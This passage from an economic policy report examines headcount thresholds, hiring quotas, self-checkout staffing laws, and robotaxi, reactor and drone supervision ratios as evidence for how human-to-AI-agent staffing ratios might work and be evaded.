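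The method requires estimating how many firms of each size would exist without the threshold. In most countries, the number of firms with n employees falls roughly in proportion to n^−β, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. French tax records show more firms than this line implies just under 50 employees, and fewer from 50 to about 58. This suggests that some firms avoid the threshold. Beyond that range, the line continues at the same slope but a lower level, which suggests that bigger firms also employ fewer people than they otherwise would, because the duties raise the cost of every worker.

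If the duties multiply labor costs by τ, the number of firms beyond the valley falls to a fraction

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

of what the original line predicts, where θ measures how fast output rises as a firm adds workers. Garicano and colleagues estimated β at about 1.8 and took θ as 0.8. Their estimate of τ was 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor, which makes T about 0.91. France would thus have about 9% fewer firms of any given size beyond the valley. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

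But employers fill in the headcount on the tax form themselves. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated headcounts from payroll records, and the spike at 49 disappeared. About half of firms just below the threshold declared fewer employees than they had, compared with about 70% of firms at 50. This suggests that roughly one firm in five near the threshold understated its size on purpose. Leaving out exactly one employee also became more common at firms with 50, and exactly two at firms with 51, which would bring the declared headcount to 49 in both cases.

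The two records disagree because firms can be fined heavily for a false payroll record but face no fine for a false headcount on the tax form. Yet unions looking for firms that should have a works council can often see only the tax figure. The share of firms with a council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passes 49, but hardly changes when the real headcount does.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting could explain much of their result. They pointed out that France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and that hours and investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as they would if firms were really avoiding new hires. But a firm that has 51 workers and declares 49 will also seem to invest more per worker. Their stronger defense is that payroll data gave similar cost estimates, because the estimates depend mainly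 on how many fewer firms there are well above the threshold, and much less on how many cluster just below it.

The spike at 49 therefore seems to be mostly misreporting, though researchers still dispute the size of any real effect on larger firms. The estimate of 3.4% of GDP is probably too high, since it assumes that firms above the threshold obey the law. Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms that understated their size went on to grow about as fast as others.

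### When firms pay instead of hiring

Austria requires firms to employ one disabled worker for every 25 other employees and taxes those that do not. In *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand For Disabled Workers?*, Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2013) found that firms that had just reached the threshold employed about 0.04 more disabled workers than they would have without the tax, a 12% increase. That is one extra job for every 25 such firms. The effect was strong at low-wage firms and weak at high-wage ones, because the tax is a flat amount that is less than a high-wage firm would pay a new employee.

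Hungary required firms with at least 20 employees to fill 5% of their jobs with disabled workers, and in 2010 it raised the annual tax for each missing worker from 174,000 forints to 964,000. *The Effects of a Disability Employment Quota* (Krekó and Telegdy, 2022) found that firms just above the threshold then employed 0.24 to 0.29 more disabled workers on average. Some firms shrank to escape the quota. If those firms were the least willing to hire disabled workers, the true effect could be as low as 0.16.

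A half-time employee at the minimum wage counted as one worker toward the quota and cost about 567,000 forints a year. A firm could therefore have saved nearly 400,000 forints by hiring such an employee instead of paying the tax, even if the employee produced nothing. Yet firms filled only 26% of the quota, and revenue from the tax rose from 0.06% of GDP to 0.24%.

Krekó and Telegdy explain this partly by the cost of finding disabled workers. The quota had less effect in regions where few disabled people lived, and adapting a workplace can also be expensive. High-wage firms were more likely to pay the tax, since it was only 31% of the cost of a full-time employee on an average wage. Ghost employment was probably rare, because a firm had to show an official certificate for each disabled worker. A ratio of humans to AI agents could similarly become little more than a tax if few people had the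 qualification it required of supervisors.

### Choosing the cheapest response

The same comparison applies to any headcount rule. If a worker costs w and produces output worth y, hiring that worker has a net cost of w − y. A firm that faces a fine of f for each missing worker, and a chance q of being caught, will hire only if

qf > w − y

and only if no other response costs less. Suppose a firm is one supervisor short for a year under a 1:5 ratio on AI agents. A supervisor costs $80,000, which is $40 an hour for 2,000 hours, and prevents mistakes worth $50,000 to the firm. The other amounts in the table are also illustrative.

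| Response | Annual cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a supervisor | Wage minus output | $80,000 − $50,000 = $30,000 |
| Stay short and risk the fine | Chance of being caught × fine | q × $50,000 |
| Register a ghost supervisor | Payment to the ghost + chance of discovery × penalty | $15,000 + r × $60,000 |
| Switch off five agents | Lost profit | 5 × $8,000 = $40,000 |
| Contract out the work of five agents | Contractor's extra charge | 5 × $7,000 = $35,000 |

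If complying with a headcount rule costs a firm $30,000, the fine for a shortfall is $50,000, and inspectors catch one shortfall in ten, staying short costs $5,000 on average and the firm ignores the rule. To make hiring cheaper than staying short, the government would have to raise the fine above $300,000 or catch more than 60% of shortfalls. Fines are often too low for the audit rate, and the same calculation applies to the fines in Rhode Island's self-checkout law.

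Automatic checks of payroll records might catch every shortfall, in which case the fine would cost the firm $50,000. A ghost supervisor, who is registered but does no work, would cost $21,000 if inspectors discovered only one ghost in ten. Hiring a working supervisor becomes the cheapest option only when inspectors discover more than a quarter of ghosts. Ghosts are a problem in Saudi Arabia because computers there can verify a registration, but inspectors must visit to find out whether anyone is working. A mandated ratio of humans to AI agents would need both automatic checks and visits.

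Firms also have more reason to evade the rule as supervisors become less useful, so it is hardest to enforce when it makes firms employ people they have no use for. If better agents reduced the value of the supervisor's work to zero, hiring would cost the full $80,000, more than any other response in the table.

A firm is likely to shrink when its last few machines or workers earn it little. In the example, the firm would switch off five agents rather than hire a supervisor if each agent earned it less than $6,000 a year. Estimates by Garicano and colleagues imply that going from 49 employees to 50 costs a French firm about a fifth of one worker's wage each year, so the firm has reason to stop at 49 if the fiftieth employee would add less profit than that.

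Contracting out is cheaper than hiring if the contractor charges less than $6,000 extra per agent and the rule doesn't count the contractor's workers. French labor law counts agency workers and contractors' employees who have worked at the site for at least a year. But the tax form leaves out agency workers, and employees and unions often can't get the records needed for the legal count, according to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022). Counting workers is even harder when the work moves abroad, as some robotaxi companies' remote assistance has.

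Splitting a firm makes sense only if the rule is looser for small firms. Two firms with 20 agents each need as many supervisors under a 1:5 ratio as one firm with 40. But if the law exempted firms with fewer than ten agents, a firm with 45 agents and nine supervisors could split into five firms with nine agents each and no supervisors. At a net cost of $30,000 per supervisor, this would save $270,000 a year, while four extra sets of accounts and managers might cost $60,000.

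Saudi Arabia limited splitting by combining the headcounts of a firm's branches within each industry, so three bakeries with 30 employees each counted as one firm with 90. In France, Garicano and colleagues found the break at 50 employees among stand-alone firms too, so splitting can't explain all of it. The break was weaker when they counted each corporate group as one firm, which suggests that some groups had divided their staff among subsidiaries.

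### Whether the jobs lasted

Despite these ways out, many firms comply. Peck found that 69% of surviving firms moved toward the Saudi quota by adding Saudis, reducing foreign staff or both. Firms that opened after the program began had a Saudi share 4.7 percentage points higher than those that opened in its first month.

Some of the hiring continued well after firms first had to meet the quota. In a lecture summarized in the King Faisal Center for Research and Islamic Studies' *Participating More* (2019), Peck reported that some previously all-male firms hired many women at once and then kept hiring them at an increasing rate. This makes sense if the main obstacle was a fixed cost, such as a separate workspace, because hiring is cheaper after the firm has paid it. A ratio on agents could have a similar effect if firms had to build monitoring tools and train supervisors, and then found the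 supervisors worth keeping.

The Saudi quotas still need heavy enforcement after 15 years. People Matters reported that inspectors found more than 80,000 violations of the hiring requirements in the first half of 2026. But the government introduced a new phase of Nitaqat in April and expects it to help create about 340,000 jobs for Saudis over three years, according to EY's *Saudi Arabia introduces next phase of Developed Nitaqat framework* (2026).

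Lalive and colleagues found that Austrian firms responded slowly after growing past the disability threshold, but that the long-run effect was about as large as the difference between firms on either side of it. In 2012 Hungary raised its threshold from 20 employees to 25, and the gap in disabled employment at the old threshold disappeared while a new one opened at 25. Other reforms that year raised the minimum wage and reduced the number of people with official disability status, but they would not explain why the gap moved to the new threshold. Most of the extra jobs at firms with 20 to 24 employees seem to have depended on the tax.

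## Self-checkout staffing laws: first reports

Self-checkout laws count machines as well as people, unlike hiring quotas and size thresholds. The first such law, in Long Beach, California, took effect on September 21, 2025. Within a year, most of the stores the city surveyed had closed their kiosks.

The ordinance covers drugstores and large food stores, about 19 by Long Beach Post's count. A store must have one employee for every three self-checkout stations it operates, and that employee can have no other duties that interfere with watching them, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2025). The store must also open a staffed lane before it turns on any station and limit self-checkout to 15 items, as LAist reported in *Long Beach is first city in the nation to impose new check-out*. Customers cannot use self-checkout to buy anything that requires identification, such as alcohol, or anything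 the store locks up or fits with a security tag.

The ratio was probably binding. Derek Smith, political director of the grocery workers' union UFCW Local 324, told LAist that one worker sometimes oversaw five or six kiosks. In the union's *Workers, Community Applaud Long Beach City Council Action on Regulating Self-Checkout*, its president, Andrea Zinder, put the number as high as seven and said the same workers were also ringing up customers or cleaning up spills. A store with one worker overseeing seven kiosks would need three workers under the new rule.

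Customers and employees enforce the ordinance by suing, and a court can award up to $1,000 per employee for each day a violation continues. Santa Ana, a nearby city with a nearly identical law, starts the penalty at $100 per employee at the store, excluding managers, supervisors and some others, and raises it by $100 a day. Under those terms, a store with 80 counted employees could owe $8,000 for the first day and $80,000 a day from the tenth. An extra attendant for 15 hours at $25 an hour would cost $375. A store that expected a lawsuit would therefore either hire an attendant or switch off kiosks.

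In *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up*, city manager Modica (2025) advised the council to rely on lawsuits for enforcement. Modica estimated that enforcement by the city would take three to five more staff and $500,000 to $1 million, or at least $26,000 for each affected store.

### How stores responded

All four Vons supermarkets in Long Beach and an Albertsons owned by the same company closed their self-checkout kiosks in late September 2025. Ralphs, a competitor, kept its kiosks open. The Vons in Belmont Shore also kept its kiosks open later that fall, according to the Long Beach Post.

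In August 2026 the city released a memo based on a survey of 13 store managers and company representatives. Ten said they had closed self-checkout entirely, and the rest had restricted it severely or moderately, according to the Long Beach Post. Several said the ordinance had led to more staff and oversight at checkout. Some retailers said they were considering the rule when deciding whether to open more stores in the city.

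The kiosk closures are the most reliable of these findings, because any customer can see whether a kiosk is on. Even if the six or so other affected stores kept all their kiosks open, about half of the affected stores closed theirs. The statements about new stores are harder to check, and retailers who want the city to loosen the rule have a reason to make them. Modica noted that several grocery stores and pharmacies had closed in Long Beach before the ordinance, so another store closing would not by itself show that the ratio caused it.

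Closing kiosks can be the cheapest way to comply. As in the cost model for agents, this depends on how much of a person's work each machine does. If a kiosk serves a third as many customers as a cashier, three kiosks replace one cashier. A 1:3 rule then requires one attendant for every cashier replaced, so the store saves nothing even if the kiosks cost nothing to run. If a kiosk serves half as many customers as a cashier, three kiosks replace one and a half cashiers, and the store still saves half a cashier's wage. The limits on what customers can buy at kiosks reduce that saving by sending more customers to staffed lanes.

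Those limits took effect with the ratio, so the closures do not show what a ratio would do by itself. A Vons spokesperson told CBS News, in *Long Beach Vons closes self-checkout lanes after city passes new law*, that the company closed its kiosks because customers could not use them to buy locked or secured items. Vons did not blame the ratio. Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association told Long Beach Post that one store may lock up its razor blades while another does not, so the software has to recognize the difference.

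Union contracts might help separate the two causes. According to a news report on UFCW Local 99's website, the ordinance largely mirrored restrictions that the union had negotiated with Albertsons, Kroger and other chains in 2025, but the contracts did not appear to ban the sale of locked items. If the contracts included a 1:3 ratio and the chains kept their kiosks running in other cities, the ban would be the more likely cause of the closures. However, New Santa Ana (2026), a local blog that opposes these laws, reported that recent contracts contained no such ratio. Software alone also seems unlikely to have kept kiosks closed for 11 months, so the lasting costs of the ratio and the item limits probably contributed.

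The survey also had no comparison group. If the same chains were closing kiosks in neighboring cities, some of the Long Beach closures might have happened without the law. The law probably did cause the first Vons closures, which came within days of it taking effect and with signs that named the ordinance.

### Jobs, waiting times and theft

Union representatives told the city that the law had lightened their members' workload, improved customer service and made stores safer. Retailers reported longer lines and confusion over the rules. The 15-item limit, for example, is hard to apply when the register lists each piece of fruit and each bottle deposit as a separate item. Petrow-Cohen (2025), in *A SoCal city's bid to combat retail theft*, had already found a month after the law took effect that employees favored it, shoppers were confused and lines were longer. The union and the retailers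 may both be right, since a worker who no longer has to watch seven machines can have an easier shift while customers wait longer.

No figures appear to have been published on how the ordinance affected hours worked, employment, theft or prices. A store can put more staff at checkout without adding staff overall by moving someone from stocking shelves to a register. Some California hospitals similarly moved nurses out of management to meet their ratios.

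Suppose six kiosks with one attendant do the work of three cashiers. If the store complies by adding a second attendant, it gains one job. If it closes the kiosks and opens three lanes, it gains two, because three cashiers replace one attendant. If it closes the kiosks and opens no lanes, it loses the attendant's job. The longer lines suggest that stores replaced only part of the lost capacity, so the number of jobs could have risen or fallen.

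Grocers also warned of higher prices, but the direct cost of an attendant seems small. At a store that sells $80,000 of groceries a day, an extra $375 is about 0.5% of sales, which shoppers would hardly notice. But New Santa Ana cites an average profit margin of 1.7% for grocers, and at that margin the extra cost would equal more than a quarter of the store's profit.

Theft was the official reason for the ordinance. California cities can regulate businesses to protect public safety, and Modica advised the council to consider whether facts connected the rule to that goal. The city had no local data showing that theft at kiosks was rising, because crime reports do not record how stores staff their checkouts. Supporters cited an international survey of 93 retailers that attributed 20% to 25% of losses to self-checkout, but the risk is hard to judge from that figure without knowing what share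 of sales went through the kiosks.

Citywide figures were also inconclusive. Reported shoplifting in Long Beach rose from 1,705 cases in 2023 to 2,519 in 2024, but in early 2025 it was 8% lower than in the same period of 2024. Modica could not tell whether thefts had fallen because California toughened its theft laws in 2024 or whether people were just reporting fewer of them.

According to New Santa Ana, grocers' internal data showed that theft in Long Beach rose by 48% after the ordinance. The grocers do not seem to have published the data. Reported shoplifting also rose by 48% between 2023 and 2024, before the ordinance existed. The matching percentages may be a coincidence, but the claim is weak evidence until the grocers release their figures.

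Any effect on theft depends on how people steal. Courtney Carranza, who handles government affairs for Albertsons and Vons, said that thieves usually walk out the front door without going near a checkout, Voice of OC reported. Rose told LAist that most stores discourage employees from intervening. An attendant would do little about thieves who walk out, but might notice a customer who scans only half a basket. Closing the kiosks prevents customers from underscanning at them.

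### The laws that followed

Two other California cities have copied Long Beach, and Rhode Island has passed the first statewide law.

| Place | In force | Required for every three kiosks | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Beach | September 21, 2025 | One attendant | Up to $1,000 per employee per day |
| Costa Mesa | April 20, 2026 | One attendant | The same, if the store does not fix the problem within 15 days |
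| Santa Ana | June 18, 2026 | One attendant | Up to $1,000 per employee per day |
| Rhode Island | January 1, 2027 | One staffed lane | A warning, then four hours' wages per day, up to $500 |

Costa Mesa's council approved its ordinance by five votes to two, according to the City of Costa Mesa's *Summary of Adopted Ordinance No. 2026-02* (2026). A customer or employee who wants to sue must first notify the store in writing and give it 15 days to comply. A store that is short of attendants only on Saturday evenings might therefore correct the problem after each complaint and never pay.

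The council plans to review the law in 2027. If the chains shared their payroll records, researchers could also use the different starting dates to compare stores of the same chain in the three cities and their neighbors.

A store in Santa Ana could avoid the city's staffing ratio by replacing its kiosks with a phone app. The adopted ordinance, City of Santa Ana's *Self-Service Checkout Operations* (2026), applies the ratio only to stations "at a fixed location", which excludes phones. Scanning and paying by phone still counts as self-checkout, so the 15-item limit applies and the store needs at least one attendant. But it would need only one, however many shoppers used the app.

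The draft in City of Santa Ana's *Second Reading of an Ordinance Establishing Staffing and Operational Standards for Self-Service* (2026) also let stores consider "operational and logistical feasibility" when deciding how to meet the ratio. A store with two attendants for seven kiosks, for example, could cite that wording in its defense in court.

San Francisco is also considering a ratio of one cashier for every three kiosks, as Hughes (2026) reported in *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts to number of*. Modica noted that a California bill with a 1:2 ratio failed in 2024, and that its successor, SB 442, dropped the ratio and required only that a store keep one staffed lane open alongside its kiosks.

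### Rhode Island's fine

Rhode Island's law sets a minimum number of staffed lanes instead of attendants. A grocery store with six kiosks will have to keep two staffed lanes open between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., except during emergencies and severe weather. Many stores probably do this already when they are busy, so the rule may affect staffing mainly in quiet hours. The law also limits what other tasks a store can give to workers who monitor kiosks, according to News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM's *Governor Signs Restrictions On Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026).

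The fine is much smaller than the cost of complying. As Rosenquist and Stilley explain in *From Long Beach to Providence*, a store gets a written warning for its first violation. After that, it pays four hours' wages for each day of violation, at the highest hourly rate for retail clerks. At $25 an hour, the fine would be $100 a day, while staffing a lane for 12 hours would cost $300. The $500 daily cap would matter only if clerks earned more than $125 an hour or the state counted several violations on the same day.

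Cashiers also serve customers, and the value of that work offsets part of their wage. Even if the state fined a store every day, staffing the lane would be cheaper only if the cashier's work was worth at least two-thirds of the wage. If the state caught one violation in ten, the work would have to be worth about 97% of the wage, and a store that valued a cashier that highly would have little reason to leave the lane closed.

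Besides risking the fine, a store that fails to correct a violation breaks Rhode Island's deceptive trade practices law, which could cost it more. A large chain may also want to avoid the publicity. But Rhode Island's stores will have much less reason than Long Beach's to close their kiosks, and also less reason to comply.

### Whether closing kiosks counts as success

When Vons closed its kiosks, Smith told the Long Beach Post that the stores were following the ordinance, which did not require them to keep self-checkout open. Smith hoped they would put people back on the registers. If they did, the closures helped cashiers more than keeping the kiosks open with the required staffing would have. Santa Ana councilman Johnathan Hernandez argued for that city's ordinance because automating union jobs would "cripple our economy". People who share this view might prefer that stores close their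 kiosks, even if the kiosks would be well supervised.

Closing kiosks removes the need to supervise them but does not improve supervision. Zinder said in a statement from UFCW Local 324 that the union wanted technology that "enhances—not replaces" workers. The union's *Santa Ana Passes "Safe Stores are Staffed Stores" Ordinance Addressing Impacts of Self-Checkout Machines* quotes a Stater Bros. employee as saying that regulation did not stop companies from using self-checkout. By that standard, the Long Beach law has mostly failed so far, because ten of the 13 stores stopped using self-checkout. Much of the burden falls on shoppers, who wait longer and gain only if theft falls or service improves enough to make up for the wait.

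Stores could close their kiosks within days because they still had registers and people who knew how to use them. A company that replaced its refund department with AI agents two years ago may no longer have the tools or trained staff to do the same. A ratio on agents would be more likely to bring back the old jobs if it took effect while some people were still doing them. A later ratio would give companies more reason to hire supervisors for their agents or send the work elsewhere.

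## Robotaxis, reactors and drones: ratios that changed with the technology

Robotaxis resemble AI agents more than self-checkout kiosks do, because the people who support them can work anywhere, including abroad. China set a ratio for these workers in 2023. The United States has none, and Waymo has about one person on duty for every 43 vehicles it owns. US regulators of nuclear reactors and drones started with fixed staffing numbers, but they let companies use fewer people if the companies show that doing so is safe.

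### China's 1:3 rule

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. This ratio was a concession to the industry, because the guidelines require a person on board every automated bus, every taxi that is not fully autonomous and, in principle, every automated truck. Only fully autonomous taxis can use remote officers instead, in designated areas and with the city government's approval. The ratio let robotaxi companies use one person where they would otherwise need three, unlike Long Beach's 1:3 rule, which made stores add attendants if they kept their kiosks open.

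The cars soon improved enough to make the limit outdated. In *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong interviewed an employee of Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, who started in 2021 as a safety operator inside a car. He might have had to take over five or six times a day then, and he expected fully driverless service to be at least seven or eight years away. Pony.ai won approval for driverless testing by the end of 2022. Its cars used to stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for advice, but now they can usually drive around it.

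In 2025 Pony.ai reported one remote assistant for every 20 vehicles and a target of one for every 30. Cheng's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving* reports that the company planned to expand its fleet to 3,500 vehicles in 2026. With all 3,500 on the road at once, it would need 1,167 assistants on duty at one for every three vehicles, 175 at one for every 20, and 117 at one for every 30.

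It is unclear how these figures fit with the ministry's limit. No published national rule appears to have replaced 1:3. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that released the English translation, had found no final version of the guidelines by October 2025. Cities may have approved looser ratios, although the guidelines mention only stricter local standards.

The two numbers may also cover different workers. The ministry's safety officers must be able to take control of a vehicle in a critical situation, but a Pony.ai employee told Wong that the company's remote assistants never control one directly. The company may have separate safety officers who are not included in the 1:20 figure. Because the job titles are so similar, a company could easily relabel one job as the other, so an inspector would need to know how much control each person has over the car.

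### Watching vehicles and answering their questions

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how their remote assistance worked. Most described a similar system. At Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, remote staff can only advise, and a truck that gets no answer should pull over safely by itself (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). Tesla's staff have more control and, as a last resort, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

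When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a pool of assistants, who don't watch particular vehicles. An assistant who is free and certified for that kind of request replies. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers.

One person can answer requests from many more vehicles than they could watch. If each of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles sent one request an hour and an assistant needed 30 seconds to handle it, the requests would keep 25 people busy on average, so 70 would be plenty. At five minutes each, they would keep 250 people busy. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise before some have to wait for attention, therefore depends largely on how often requests come and how long they take.

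These numbers are only illustrative, because every company refused to tell Markey how often its vehicles need help. Waymo did say that its cars now send fewer requests for help per mile, and that it would adjust staffing accordingly.

The published ratios also count staff differently. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Waymo therefore probably uses at least 290 assistants in total, or about one for every ten vehicles.

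According to Wong, Goldman Sachs estimates that the robotaxi industry has one remote worker for every six vehicles. If that counts everyone employed, there would be about one worker on duty for every 25 vehicles.

| Figure | Vehicles per person | People counted | Vehicles counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rule, 2023 | At most 3 | Remote safety officers who can take control | Driverless taxis |
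| Pony.ai, 2025 | 20 | Remote assistants | Unclear |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | Assistants on duty | Whole fleet, including parked cars |
| Waymo, same month | About 10 | All assistants, estimated from shifts | Whole fleet, including parked cars |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | 6 | Remote operations staff | Unclear |

A law that required one person for every ten vehicles, without specifying who counts, could leave Waymo's staffing unchanged or require it to quadruple the number of people on duty, depending on whether the ratio covered everyone employed or only those on duty.

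Goldman expects the ratio to reach 1:26 by 2035, when it forecasts about six million robotaxis worldwide. That would mean about 230,000 remote jobs, up from roughly 1,200 for the 7,000 robotaxis of 2025. Keeping the 2025 ratio of about 1:6 would create a million jobs if the fleet grew just as large, but the extra wages would make rides more expensive and the fleet smaller. Even a million jobs would be far fewer than the drivers needed for six million ordinary taxis.

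The work is also changing. One Pony.ai assistant told Wong that much of her day goes to reminding passengers to fasten their seat belts or close the doors. As cars need less help with driving, a ratio meant for safety would increasingly make companies pay for customer service. A ban on distracting side duties, like Long Beach's, would not prevent this, because customer service is part of a remote assistant's job.

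### When the whole fleet stops

A shared pool of assistants works because vehicles rarely need help at the same time. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 shows what can happen when they do. If every vehicle stops at once and each needs t minutes of attention, a company with one assistant for every k vehicles takes kt minutes to help them all. At five minutes each, that is 15 minutes with a 1:3 ratio, 25 minutes with 1:5, and more than three and a half hours with 1:43.

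A blackout in one city is easier to handle because Waymo's pool of assistants serves all its cities. If 1,000 vehicles stopped in San Francisco and all 70 assistants worked only on those, they could deal with them in about 70 minutes. Even if a 1:5 rule counted only those 1,000 vehicles, Waymo would need 200 people on duty, who could do the same work in 25 minutes. But most of those people would have little to do on an ordinary day.

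Some emergency work is hard to speed up. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over by themselves, but an assistant then spent several hours checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside. The company can't quickly hire more people for such a day, because new assistants train for about a month and then typically work under one-on-one supervision for six more months.

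A company can also run fewer vehicles. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will bring in more, move requests to another center or make fewer robotaxis available. A binding ratio would encourage companies to hold back vehicles every day, even when the assistants had time to spare.

More remote staff would not help with a car that can't be moved remotely. In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. The Office of Senator Dave Cortese cited the incident in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The final law requires companies to send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one. It also allows fines of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks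 emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after such a request, according to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. This gives companies a reason to keep staff near the cars, but a ratio based on remote assistants would not count those staff.

### Remote assistants in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where the company manages them through contractors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, found that none of the other six companies used assistants abroad. His office objected that overseas staff receive information later, don't need a US driver's license and may work under foreign data-protection laws.

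The delay seems to be the weakest of these objections. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an overseas center, compared with 150 for an American one. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Waymo's assistants take seconds to reply, so an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference. Delay also has causes other than distance. Motional's staff all work in Las Vegas, and information from its cars still takes 300 milliseconds to reach them.

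The objection about driver's licenses is more reasonable, since assistants need to understand American roads. Waymo requires its Philippine staff to hold a local license and trains them in the road rules of the places its cars serve. A test on those rules would address the concern more directly than a US license, which also requires a person to be physically able to drive. Motional makes an exception for a few assistants who can't get a license because of a disability.

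The investigation's most worrying evidence concerns assistants' mistakes more than their location. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Markey's report does not establish where the assistant was or whether they were rushed. A stricter ratio might have given a hurried assistant time to look again, but it would not have corrected one who misread the scene.

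Lawmakers have shown more interest in where assistants work than in how many there are. The location rule in SB 1246 does not affect Waymo's Philippine centers, because it covers only remote drivers and Waymo says it uses none. Yet the law's opening findings state that anyone "providing remote input" to a vehicle must be in the country.

A federal bill would close this gap for driverless trucks. The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers to be in the United States or its territories, as Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reported in May. It would also require a person on board any automated commercial vehicle that carries minors or certain hazardous materials, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, which amounts to a 1:1 ratio for those vehicles. Senator Edward J. Markey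 has promised a separate bill on the location and qualifications of remote assistants, signal delays and reporting, but his office did not mention a ratio when it announced the bill.

A rule requiring remote assistants to work in the United States would cost most of Waymo's rivals nothing, since their assistants already do. Some companies advertise this. Bot Auto, a driverless truck company in Houston, has committed to keeping these jobs in the country and says this makes its service more resilient, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

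Unions that want more American jobs from robotaxis would need both a ratio and a location rule. With only a ratio, Waymo would probably offshore more work, because it would have to fill hundreds more seats and could do so more cheaply in the Philippines. A location rule alone would bring about 35 seats back to the United States, or roughly 150 jobs across all shifts.

### Twelve reactors in one control room

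The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets minimum crew sizes for nuclear plants in a table it adopted after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift, all of them licensed. Two reactors run from one control room need at least two senior operators and three others. The table has no entry for three or more reactors in one control room.

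NuScale, an Oregon company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and a single control room. If the table's pattern of one more operator per additional reactor had continued, the plant would have needed 13 operators as well as the senior ones. NuScale instead asked the NRC to base the crew size on the crew's workload. The reactors can shut down and cool themselves without pumps or human action, so operators have fewer urgent tasks in an accident than at an older plant.

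NuScale tested this by putting crews through demanding scenarios in a control-room simulator. It measured their workload, their awareness of what was happening and whether they completed their tasks. The NRC reviewed the methods and results. It first accepted a crew of six licensed operators for 12 reactors, then a crew of three in 2021. The plant could therefore have one operator for every four reactors, compared with four operators per reactor at an older plant.

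The evidence comes only from simulators, because nobody has built the 12-reactor plant. The NRC certified the design in January 2023, but later that year a group of utilities canceled what would have been the first NuScale plant in the United States. Still, the NRC had more evidence than China's ministry or California's legislature, because it could see how crews handled problems at several reactors at once. In 2024 it proposed letting developers of other new reactors justify their own staffing in a similar way.

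### From one drone per pilot to many

Since 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has allowed a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time under its standard rules, known as Part 107. But it can waive the limit for anyone who shows they can safely fly more. Drone light shows depend on these waivers, which let one pilot fly hundreds of drones along programmed paths.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The proposal would let one person oversee several aircraft if the system was designed and tested for it, but it did not set a single ratio for the whole industry. Under the simpler of two kinds of authorization, a delivery company could have up to 100 active aircraft and a surveying company up to 25. A company that wanted more would need a certificate, which involves closer review.

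A fleet limit reduces the damage if a company overestimates how many aircraft one person can handle, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone is paying attention. It also gives the FAA time to learn from small fleets before it approves large ones. A regulator could do the same for AI agents by letting a firm start with a few hundred and add more if those caused few problems.

### Who produces the evidence

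A fixed ratio is easy to enforce but hard to keep up to date. China's 1:3 limit was less than two years old when Pony.ai reported a ratio of 1:20. Regulators can avoid this problem by letting companies qualify through testing to run more machines per person, and each kind of AI agent can have its own test. But this does little to protect jobs, because companies will run the tests mainly to show that they need fewer people.

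The main objection is that companies produce the evidence themselves. NuScale designed and ran its own trials, and it would save money if they succeeded. SB 1246 gives robotaxi companies similar influence. They must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, but they calculate that number from their own hazard analysis and planning. A company that doesn't consider a citywide blackout will plan for too few sessions.

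Outside audits help only if they cover the right risks. In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, check its remote assistance against the industry's own best practices. Auditors spent several days at a center and confirmed that Waymo followed them. The blackout came the month after Waymo announced the results. The audit looked at training and daily operations, and its findings may have been correct, but it did not prevent the overload.

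Regulators can reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the test themselves. California could stage an unannounced blackout drill and measure how long calls go unanswered. The state will also get some evidence from real incidents, because SB 1246 requires companies to report response times every quarter and the state to publish summaries. A company that has not passed a test could stay at a cautious default such as 1:5, which would give it a reason to share data it now keeps confidential. Waymo refused to give Markey its ratio of operators to vehicles, even though it published the size of its fleet and the number of assistants on duty.

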